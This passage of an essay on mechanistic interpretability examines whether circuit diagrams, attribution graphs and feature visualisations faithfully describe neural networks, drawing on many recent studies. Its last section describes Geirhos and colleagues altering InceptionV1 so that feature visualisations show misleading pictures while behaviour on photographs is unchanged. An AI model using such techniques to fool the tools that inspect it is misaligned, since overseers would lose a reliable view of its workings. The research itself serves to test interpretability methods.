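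Lastly, a cross-layer transcoder can collapse steps that the network takes one after another, as it did with the features for Copenhagen and Denmark. One reason to expect such chains in the original network is that, in many models, later layers write larger and larger vectors to the residual stream. The network therefore has to keep amplifying a piece of information so that newer material doesn't obscure it. A cross-layer feature can do this amplification in one step by writing to all later layers at once.

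This makes the shorter graph less suitable for predicting the results of experiments. If the original network passes the information from layer to layer, an interruption halfway could stop it from reaching the last layers, but in the replacement model the early feature would still reach them directly.

### Bringing attention back

Kamath and colleagues' method splits attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which restores the missing step in the "Aunt Sally" case. The features still come from a trained dictionary, so the method still relies on a stand-in for the network. But it makes claims about why a head attends to a word explicit enough that researchers can now test them.

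*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) works with the network's own components, so it needs no trained features. It scores how strongly each component's output affects later attention layers and, separately, later MLPs. To test the scores, the researchers subtracted a component's output from what the later attention layers or the later MLPs receive, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation between score and damage within a layer was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. This is good evidence about which connections matter in the original network, including those that change where it attends. But the scores don't explain what information a connection carries, which is what the labels in an attribution graph are for.

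### Drawing circuits in the network's own neurons

Arora and colleagues use MLP neurons as nodes, so their diagrams have no transcoder standing in for the network and no reconstruction errors. They test the finished circuits on the original model.

Calculating the arrows still involves a simplified model, though. To work out how much one neuron contributes to another, the method freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling and the neurons' non-linear functions at their values on the prompt. *ADAG*, the later paper by Arora and colleagues, calls this a locally linear replacement model. The numbers on the arrows between the network's own neurons therefore come from a linear approximation of the network.

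Some of these numbers also depend on a convention. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two quantities. If these are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and removing either factor loses all 12. Crediting each factor with 12 would give a total of 24, so the method credits each with 6, although the network never computes that value.

Arora and colleagues used the method to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. They then strengthened or suppressed each group in the original model, and for five of the six, the model's top answer changed as expected. Suppressing "Texas", for example,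 led the model to name the capital of a different state.

Arora and colleagues found the intermediate step without using a transcoder, so the agreement makes it less likely that the transcoder created the step. Their result is only indirect evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they studied a different network. Selecting 23 of 257 neurons also leaves room for researchers to find the groups they expect. The experiments could still have failed, however, and they did fail for the group labelled "state".

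### Training networks that people can read

Researchers can also change the network instead of the diagram. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a researcher could follow them individually.

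One of their circuits decides how to close a piece of quoted text in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 arrows, and it works as follows:

- In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark.
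- The head copies the value that gives the type of mark, and the model predicts the matching one.

The arrows are the network's own weights, and the diagram shows why the head attends where it does. Gao and colleagues tested the circuits on 20 tasks. When they held every node outside the circuit at its average activity, the network still performed at the level they had aimed for. Deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

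Another diagram led to the surprising prediction that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists. To decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If two of the first ten tokens carry a signal of 1, the average is 0.2, but if no others carry it, the average falls to 0.05 after 40 tokens. The model did lose track in long lists, even with all its other parts running, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The diagram described the network directly, without a stand-in, though a diagram of a stand-in could also have led to this prediction by luck.

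The method needs no stand-in, but it studies a different kind of network from ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues say that their networks are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also chose three circuits for close study because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day of work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a large share of the weights in weight-sparse networks can be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary networks.

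Gao and colleagues propose explaining an ordinary network by training a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They call the sparse model an interpretable replacement. Whether its circuits also describe the ordinary network depends on how faithfully the bridges translate.

### Checking the graph against the original

Other researchers keep the transcoder and test it more strictly. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. They took the 30 most influential features from each of 86 graphs. They then removed one feature at a time from the original model and measured the change in the other 29, which gave 870 pairs per graph. They used the original model because an experiment in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition. The original model also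 recalculated its attention patterns after each removal, so the test included effects that frozen attention patterns would have hidden.

The average correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for graphs that explain features of the image and 0.55 for graphs that explain features of the text. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Pairs with a large predicted influence followed the prediction fairly well. Among the other pairs, actual effects could differ tenfold or more even when the predictions were similar. Readers can therefore trust the thick arrows in these graphs more than the thin ones.

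Mazur and colleagues also report the share of each explained feature's input that comes from each source. In the image graphs, other features supplied 46% of it on average and error nodes 30%. In the text graphs, features supplied 84%. Their method can also trace a feature that is off, because it explains the feature's input before the threshold applies. This partly fills the gap about silent features, but only for the one feature the researcher chose to explain.

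Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, also left attention free. They sorted the features in graphs for Gemma-2-2B into labelled groups, then tried to change the model's answers to questions about state capitals by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another. The model named the second state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% with the same number of random features from the same layers, and 4.2% with the features that the graph ranked as most influential.

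For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from several combinations of groups and searched for a strength that worked. The controls also got a search for strength, so that search does not explain the difference. The experiment is strong evidence that the labelled features correspond to something the original network uses. It provides less evidence about the arrows, since a swap can succeed even if the graph has the wrong connections between the groups. The method worked much less well on some other subjects, with a success rate of 18.9% for the first names of painters.

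The size of an effect can depend more on the stand-in than on the network. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, and changing this feature changed both the final word of the next line and the words leading up to it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) repeated the experiment on open models with several publicly available transcoders. The strength of the effect varied by six orders of magnitude between transcoders. In one setting, swapping a single injected feature raised the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The models may still plan, but the size of the effect does not measure how much they do.

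### Saying what would count as planning

A test is more useful when the claim is about the network from the beginning. Hanna and Ameisen do this for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They point out that a model could print 0, 2, 4, 6 without any plan, although an observer could easily predict its later outputs from its activity. They therefore set two conditions for saying that a model plans a word:

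- *Forward planning*: something inside the model represents the word and causes the model to produce it later.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that fit.

The main example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some idea of the word that will follow. In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, features for "accountant" activated features for saying "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many mistakes.

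Hanna and Ameisen then checked whether the effect runs along the path in the graph, since the "accountant" features might have promoted "an" directly, without the step in between. When they froze all the other features, changing the planning features had a much weaker effect, as expected if the middle step matters. On rhyming couplets, however, they found that even large Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the preceding words to suit it.

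These experiments test the stand-in but still rely on it, because the features that the researchers changed came from transcoders. The two conditions do not depend on transcoders, so other methods can test them too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies rhyming by replacing the network's entire activity at one token and layer with activity from a run heading for a different rhyme. If the output changes to the new rhyme, that location contributes to the plan. The paper distinguishes such locations from those where an observer can only read off the coming rhyme. This test needs no stand-in, but it shows only where the plan is, not the steps the model takes to carry it out.

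### Comparing a diagram with a known answer

The most direct check would use a network whose workings are already known. Conmy and colleagues did this for component circuits by testing ACDC on two small compiled transformers. ACDC's success depended on the type of intervention.

*FlyHack* (2026) found a similar dependence in a larger test, using a model of vision whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real nerve cells. The researchers removed each connection in turn and compared the true effect with faster estimates of the kind that many circuit diagrams rely on. In one version of the test, they replaced a connection's signal with its average instead of setting it to zero. Estimates designed for this replacement had an average correlation of 0.872 with the true effects. Estimates designed for setting connections to zero had a correlation of only 0.126, although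 they still ranked the most important connections highly. The number on an arrow therefore applies only to the kind of change it was calculated for.

Neither test involves a trained stand-in. The compiled transformers came with a known program, and the model of vision came with a complete list of effects, which is not the same as knowing its algorithm. To test an attribution graph this way, researchers would have to train a transcoder on a compiled network and check whether the graph recovers the program. Success would still leave some doubt about ordinary language models, because a compiled network may keep its variables more separate than a trained one does. Failure would be more informative, because it would show that a transcoder can miss the mechanism even in a simple network.

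## Is there one correct diagram for a behaviour?

Two very different diagrams of the same behaviour can pass the same tests. What each one shows depends on why both pass. If the network produces the behaviour in two ways at once, both diagrams show something real but neither is complete. If the search method had to choose between parts that would have worked equally well, some of the detail in each diagram reflects the search rather than the network. If the diagrams describe the same activity in different terms, they need not disagree.

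### How many diagrams can pass

Méloux and colleagues counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example was a network that had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from the network, they cut out every possible circuit and ran each one alone, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent labellings per circuit. Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looked for neurons where swaps between inputs had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them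 in the network.

Larger networks had more alternatives. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four gates. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation did not identify a unique one either.

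In these totals, Méloux and colleagues count any two different explanations as incompatible, even if they differ only in which neurons run the same algorithm. But a network can hold the same value in two places, and then both placements are right. The totals are good evidence that the tests rule out too few explanations, but they do not show how many of the surviving ones are false.

### Different descriptions of the same activity

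Some of the labellings differ less than their number suggests. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is labelled OR if everything above 0 counts as "on", and AND if only 2 does. The labels of later neurons have to fit this choice, which rules out some combinations. Still, both labels correctly describe the same three values, but each leaves out one distinction between them, so "adds its inputs" would be a better label than either.

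A description can also fit a network because the translation between them performs the computation itself. In causal abstraction, this translation is the alignment between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. These are mainly that different inputs produce different activity in the network, and that every possible output results from some activity.

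These conditions are enough because the translation can be a huge table. Suppose a layer holds a different, meaningless code number for every input. Next to each code, the table lists the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. To carry out a swap, we look up the value for the source input, combine it with the rest of the base run to find the required output, and write into the layer a code that produces that output. The network then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts because the algorithm is already built into the table.

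Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They fitted flexible alignments to untrained language models with random weights, using the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The models passed 100% of the swaps. Flexible alignments also fitted the smallest models in Pythia, a family of open language models, even though these models cannot do the task.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, which means assuming that the network stores each variable along certain directions in its activity. The assumption is often reasonable, but there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways, and a linear search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. A perfect score therefore means little unless one also knows how flexible the alignment was. A useful control would be to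 fit the same kind of alignment to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that this comparison would be informative, because simpler alignments were enough for a perfect fit as training progressed.

### What the search method decides

Methods that remove arrows one at a time can produce different circuits even if the network has only one mechanism. Suppose a behaviour needs at least one of two arrows, *a* and *b*. If the method tests *a* first, it removes *a* because *b* is enough to preserve the behaviour, and it then has to keep *b*. If it tests *b* first, it keeps *a* instead.

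Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured this effect for ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm. They changed only the order in which it went through the attention heads in each layer. The resulting circuits had 353 arrows on average. Of the 608 arrows that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. The numbering of heads within a layer has no meaning, so this variation is not evidence about the network's mechanism.

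The choice of prompts can have a similar effect, which is easier to mistake for a discovery. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a text of the form A B C D … A B C, where the letters stand for unrelated words, the model should predict D. The researchers varied only how common the words were. For each model, they ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions, four frequency bands and a control that mixed them, with new words each time. This gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

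In the four larger models, two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two circuits from different bands. Circuits from the same band shared on average 38% to 59% of the arrows that appeared in either one, and circuits from different bands shared 37% to 56%. Someone who extracted a single circuit per band could easily have concluded that the models have separate machinery for rare words, because the circuits differed between bands and, in the largest model, those for rare words kept more arrows than those for common ones.

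To test this, the researchers started with the arrows common to all five conditions and added the arrows found only for one band. The improvement on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on the band the arrows came from, whereas arrows that did something special for rare words should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones. The researchers call this "phantom specialization". They also swapped internal activity between runs with rare and common words, and in the four larger models the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time.

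The one real difference between rare and common words was that the models' answers settled later for rare words, about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. Comparing the circuits' arrows would not have revealed this.

To check that the method could detect specialization where it exists, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one opening token, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word in the prompt and copy the word after it. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and give an answer it had memorized during training. In six of the models, they confirmed by separate ablations that copying depended on attention heads and memorized answers depended on MLPs. They then extracted circuits from these six as before. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their arrows, while circuits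 for different rules shared 21%, not far above the 14% expected from their sizes alone. The arrows specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The control makes it much more likely that the differences between frequency bands came from the search. But the two rules used clearly separate parts of the network, and the search could still miss a subtler difference. For example, ACDC keeps or deletes each arrow for all positions in the text at once, so it would not detect rare and common words using the same arrow at different positions.

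A loose test can hide such problems. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections not in the diagram. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the arrows common to all conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit that passes only the loose test may have the right boxes, but the test is weak evidence for its arrows.

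### Are all the alternatives at work?

Chen and colleagues think many of the alternatives are real. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible, again using the "Mary and John" sentences. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its arrows. One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 arrows and shared only 96. Each circuit produced the right name every time, even with all the other arrows set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, and not just backups that become active when something breaks.

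Another of the paper's tests makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit and keeping the rest of the network reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 arrows remained. If the second circuit were an independent mechanism, it should still have worked. Perhaps both circuits rely on some of the 96 arrows they share, or perhaps the second works only when the rest of the network is inactive. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal reduces the network to guessing, so this outcome is partly by design, but the second circuit still did not act as a backup for the first.

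Their smallest circuit also shows that a circuit can do a task alone without showing how the whole network does it. It has only three arrows, from the input to the first MLP, from there to one attention head in the second-to-last layer, and from that head to the output. It gives the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of names it attends to. The three arrows supply the information the head copies, but nothing that could direct its attention, so it presumably attends to all words equally. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than the score of "Mary", which occurs once. If this explanation is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names. In the whole network, the head also receives other inputs and attends selectively.

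Chen and colleagues argue that even these three arrows are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they excluded all three from the search, it no longer found good circuits for the whole task, but it did find good circuits when they split the sentences by the order of the names. The split makes the task easier, though. If the sentence always begins "Mary and John" and John is always the one repeated, the right answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed without detecting any repetition.

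They also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits exist. It starts from the fact that different sets of numbers can have the same total. If four parts of a network contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a score, the first and last together contribute 5, and so do the middle two, although the two pairs have nothing in common. The more parts there are, the more sets one can form, and at some point two of them must nearly agree. The proof relies on four assumptions:

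- The network does not rescale its vectors.
- The contributions of the parts simply add up, apart from a small error.
- The top answer leads the runner-up by at least some margin on every prompt.
- Using a circuit in place of the full network changes every score by less than half that margin.

The last assumption is strong. The counting argument shows only that two circuits give nearly the same scores as each other, and both could be wrong. The assumption ensures that they also give the network's answer.

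The main theorem also assumes a matching pair of circuits, and a separate counting condition is meant to guarantee that such a pair exists. In the proof, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable parts, because each of its twelve layers has twelve heads and an MLP. These parts can form at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. If each prompt gets a single score, sorted into one of ten ranges, then 47 prompts allow 10⁴⁷ combinations of ranges. That is more than the number of circuits, so counting alone no longer guarantees that two circuits agree. Real networks may still contain matching pairs, because their scores on similar prompts are related, but researchers would have to find them by experiment. The proof makes non-uniqueness plausible but does not establish it for any particular network.

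#### Scar and Simba

A similar question arises for groups of neurons. The company Goodfire tested the language model Qwen3-32B on a riddle about *The Lion King*, which the model correctly answered with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. When it removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability was 0.91. The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether removing others would have had the same effect.

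Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated this with three smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz overwrote the neurons, rather than removing them, with their values from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz tested all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of each group.

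| Model | Questions on which the full group flipped the answer | Of these, questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Here "flipped" means that the model came to prefer the answer to the first step, such as "Simba". Random neurons never had this effect.

On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. In Llama and Gemma, any two subsets that flip the answer must overlap, because a group of 12 neurons cannot contain two separate subsets of 7 or more. Qwen's group had room for separate subsets, but the four subsets that Yavuz checked by letting the model write out its answer all contained the same two neurons.

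Two subsets that share no neuron need not be two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead of "Scar" over "Simba" by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5, any three neurons are enough to reverse it, and the 12 can be divided into four separate groups of three. If the lead is 6.5, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs. Yavuz's results fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits but for only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the direction of the difference.

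Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual check against random neurons and still have little to do with the question being asked. In a smaller Qwen model, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on questions about capital cities, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons were active at nearly the same level whatever the question, so they seem to be necessary to the model but not to store anything about Paris or Stockholm.

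### Redrawing and changes of gauge

Physicists also have alternative diagrams for one reaction, but they know exactly how the alternatives are related. Redrawing a diagram, as in Passon's Compton example, does not change its formula. Changing the gauge goes further and changes the amplitudes of the individual diagrams.

Gauge is a freedom in how one describes electric and magnetic fields. It is a little like the freedom to measure heights from sea level or from the floor of a valley, which changes every height but not the difference in height between two places. In Compton scattering, the calculation describes the incoming photon by a polarization vector, a list of four numbers. Adding any multiple c of the photon's energy and momentum to this list gives another description of the same photon. The amplitudes of the two lowest-order diagrams then change to

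M₁ + cX and M₂ − cX

where X is the same quantity in both. The sum stays the same. If the amplitudes were 3 and −2 in one description, for example, they might be 5 and −4 in another, and the total would be 1 in both.

Gauge freedom is a further reason not to take one of these diagrams as a picture of what happened. Interference already prevents us from dividing the probability among the diagrams. Even the amplitude of a single diagram is not a fact about the collision, because it depends on the choice of gauge, which nothing in nature determines. In the full Standard Model, the list of diagrams can also change, because some gauges require extra diagrams with lines for "ghosts", which no detector could register. The muon diagram of quantum electrodynamics avoids this dependence on gauge only because it is the sole diagram at its order, so its amplitude is the total amplitude at that order.

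Some numbers in circuit diagrams similarly depend on a choice. For example, when two factors are multiplied, Arora and colleagues credit each with half the product. A different split would leave the neuron's output the same, so no experiment on the network will show which split is right.

Two circuits with different arrows are not related like two gauges, however, because their arrows stand for connections that exist in the network, and researchers can cut each one and see what happens. There is also no formula that turns one of the 75 circuits into another, as there is for a change of gauge. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe motion in different terms but make the same predictions. The comparison suits the neuron that researchers can label either AND or OR, but it suits a dispute about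 where the network stores a value less well, because overwriting the activity in both places can help to settle that dispute.

### Is the shared structure what the diagrams depict?

In physics, the natural response to multiple descriptions is to treat as real only what they all agree on. For networks, the corresponding proposal is that the diagrams depict what all valid circuits have in common. Whether this works depends on what one compares.

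Comparing arrows does not work well. Suppose a city has two bridges over a river. Every route from north to south uses a bridge, but neither bridge is on every route, so a map of only the streets common to all routes would have no bridge. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared circuits from five conditions. The arrows common to all five recovered 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest, probably because larger models have more interchangeable connections.

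Keeping only the arrows found in at least three of the five conditions worked better. In the models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. This is a practical way to filter out arrows that the search included by chance, but it does not define the mechanism in general. If ten arrows were equally good and each circuit contained one of them at random, the core might leave out all ten because no single one appeared in three circuits.

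Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 20 circuits for the "Mary and John" task. More than 7,000 arrows appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 arrows, run alone, still gave the right name more than 90% of the time, so the circuits did share something important, although Chen and colleagues take the small number as evidence against a common mechanism. The shared part may not be the whole network's method, since the three-arrow circuit that seems to count names comes from the same 11 arrows.

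Comparing what the parts do is more promising. In the copying task, all the circuits contained induction heads and the earlier heads that these depend on. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head were among the components common to all conditions. The description "find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word" is therefore true of every circuit, even though many of their arrows differ. On this proposal, the circuits jointly depict the procedure in that description, and where their arrows differ, each circuit shows only one possible way of filling in the details.

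Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, turn a related idea into a test. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not change the mechanism. They then check whether a network's internal activity is more like its own variants' than the other network's. If the two are about equally similar, the networks probably share an interpretation, and the score is close to 1.

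They tried this on networks built to check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the underlying programs sorted the numbers, and two counted them. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the "Mary and John" task, the scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were high (0.73 and 0.92), while the score between the families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

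The test can show that two networks have something in common without anyone drawing it. But Sun and Toneva need a circuit first, to know which parts they can safely change. If a network has several circuits for a task, a part outside one circuit may belong to another, and changing it could alter the mechanism.

The features that all valid diagrams share can also be too few to explain anything. Every correct diagram of a network that adds three numbers will show that the output depends on all three, which is already obvious from the outputs. To learn more, researchers have to investigate where the diagrams differ. If one circuit contains arrow *a* and another has *b* in its place, they can remove *a* alone, *b* alone, and then both from the original network. If the behaviour survives each single removal but not the double one, the network can use either arrow, and a better diagram would show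 both and mark them as alternatives. To find out whether both normally contribute or one takes over only when the other is missing, researchers would also have to check whether the effect of *b* grows when they remove *a*. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not remove several circuits together in this way, and they regard real redundancy in their models as possible but not demonstrated.

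## What pictures and labels of single features show

Without labels on its boxes, a circuit diagram would show which parts of a network affect which others, but not that the network gets from Dallas to the capital by way of Texas. Researchers write these labels by examining one feature at a time. For networks that process images, they often generate a picture that strongly activates the feature. For language models, they read passages of text in which the feature is active. In both cases they have to guess what the examples have in common, and if the guess is wrong, the diagram misdescribes the computation even when its arrows are accurate.

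### Generating a picture

The usual way to generate a picture is activation maximisation, also called feature visualisation. One starts with an image of random noise and runs it through the trained network. For each pixel, one calculates whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the activity of the chosen unit, which can be a neuron or a learned feature. One then changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and repeats the process, often thousands of times. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

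x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f is the unit's activation and η is the size of the step. The procedure climbs to a nearby peak of f, which need not be the highest one, so different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

This plain version rarely produces anything that people can recognise. Neurons often respond most strongly to very fine patterns, as an essay by the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems explains, and the image fills up with them. Researchers therefore add a penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the formula

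x* = arg max [s(x) − λ R(x)]

which means that x* is the image for which the expression in brackets is largest. Here s(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ determines how much the penalty counts. A common choice for R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle.

An image with two pixels is enough to show the effect. Let their brightness be a and b, each between 0 and 1, and suppose the unit responds to the contrast between them, s = a − b. Without a penalty, the best image has a = 1 and b = 0, a white pixel next to a black one. If the penalty is the square of the contrast, one has to maximise

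(a − b) − λ (a − b)²

For λ = 2, this is largest when the contrast is 0.25, so the picture shows two similar greys. The unit is unchanged and still responds four times as strongly to the hard edge, but someone who saw only the picture would conclude that the unit detects gentle shading.

Zhou and colleagues describe the penalty as a hidden assumption about which images are likely. The picture then mixes what the unit responds to with what the penalty favours. Their method replaces the penalty with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images. They tested it against two older methods on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, and tuned all three to produce similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made it. The new method averaged 2.92, and the older ones 1.92 and 1.95.

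Images that activate a feature about equally can differ a lot in how meaningful they look, and the clearer ones aren't necessarily more accurate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that preferring natural-looking images can hide unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

Researchers also adjust the method itself. The essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that they keep a change only if it makes the pictures easier to understand. Intelligible pictures are therefore weak evidence that networks learn intelligible features, because researchers would have revised a method whose pictures made no sense.

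The same problem arises when researchers choose among finished pictures. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity to generate several images for a brain region that responds to faces. The image that looked most like a face did not produce the highest predicted activation, and the paper recommends choosing representative images by eye. This is sensible when neuroscientists already know what the region responds to, but for an unfamiliar unit, the choice would depend on the researcher's expectations.

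### What is it a picture of?

Most viewers assume that the picture shows what the unit detects, so if the picture is full of curves, they take the unit for a curve detector. This was correct for the curve neurons in InceptionV1, but Olah's team knew that only because they had also read the weights and tested the neurons on other images.

A more cautious viewer would conclude only that this image activates the unit very strongly, which it was optimised to do. We may not learn much from this about how the unit responds to ordinary images, since the optimised image usually produces far more activity than any photograph. Similarly, a smoke alarm presumably responds most strongly to thick black smoke right underneath it, but we can't infer from this whether burnt toast will set it off.

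A third reading comes from the study of visual culture. Offert (2018), in *Images of Image Machines. Visual Interpretability in Computer Vision for Art*, argued that these images deserve attention because of their "peculiar representational status". Some scholars now call them "technical metapictures", after the art historian W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures. On this view, the images are about machine seeing and show how much it differs from ours. The plain method gives the most direct picture of what a unit responds to, but that picture looks like noise. Each constraint that makes it legible also makes it less faithful to the network. This fits Walton's theory of pictures as props for the imagination, since we may see a dog in the image whether or not the unit has anything to do with dogs.

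Someone who reads the pictures this way can still learn from them. If the picture for a network's "fence" output contains human figures as well as wire mesh, that is a reason to check whether many of the training photographs show people behind fences.

However, the noisy picture may not be closer to how the network normally works. If photographs never contain such fine patterns, the noisy picture is as misleading about ordinary use as the polished one. Explainable Intelligent Systems notes that nobody has conclusively shown whether photographs contain these patterns.

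### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its ordinary behaviour. They altered InceptionV1 so that a unit that responds to feathers in photographs produced a picture of, say, a doughnut. To do this they added a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images that occur during visualisation. If F is the activation of the original feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit, the new unit's activation is in essence

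A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The search then climbs towards doughnuts, although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, they could make the picture show the *Mona Lisa*. They also found a method that needs no classifier. Visualisation produces much higher activations than photographs do, so they added units that stay inactive until the activity exceeds anything photographs cause. In another network, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

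Ordinary networks presumably don't contain such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used its output units because each is known to stand for one class of object, such as cats. If the picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, the earlier layers should process it much as they process photographs of cats. But in about the first two-thirds of the layers, photographs of unrelated objects produced activity at least as similar to that of cat photographs as the picture did. The picture's similarity to cat photographs rose only in the last third.

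Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. A picture for "cat" may still correctly identify what the output unit stands for. But the picture activates that unit along a different path through the network than a photograph does, and a circuit diagram is supposed to show the path.

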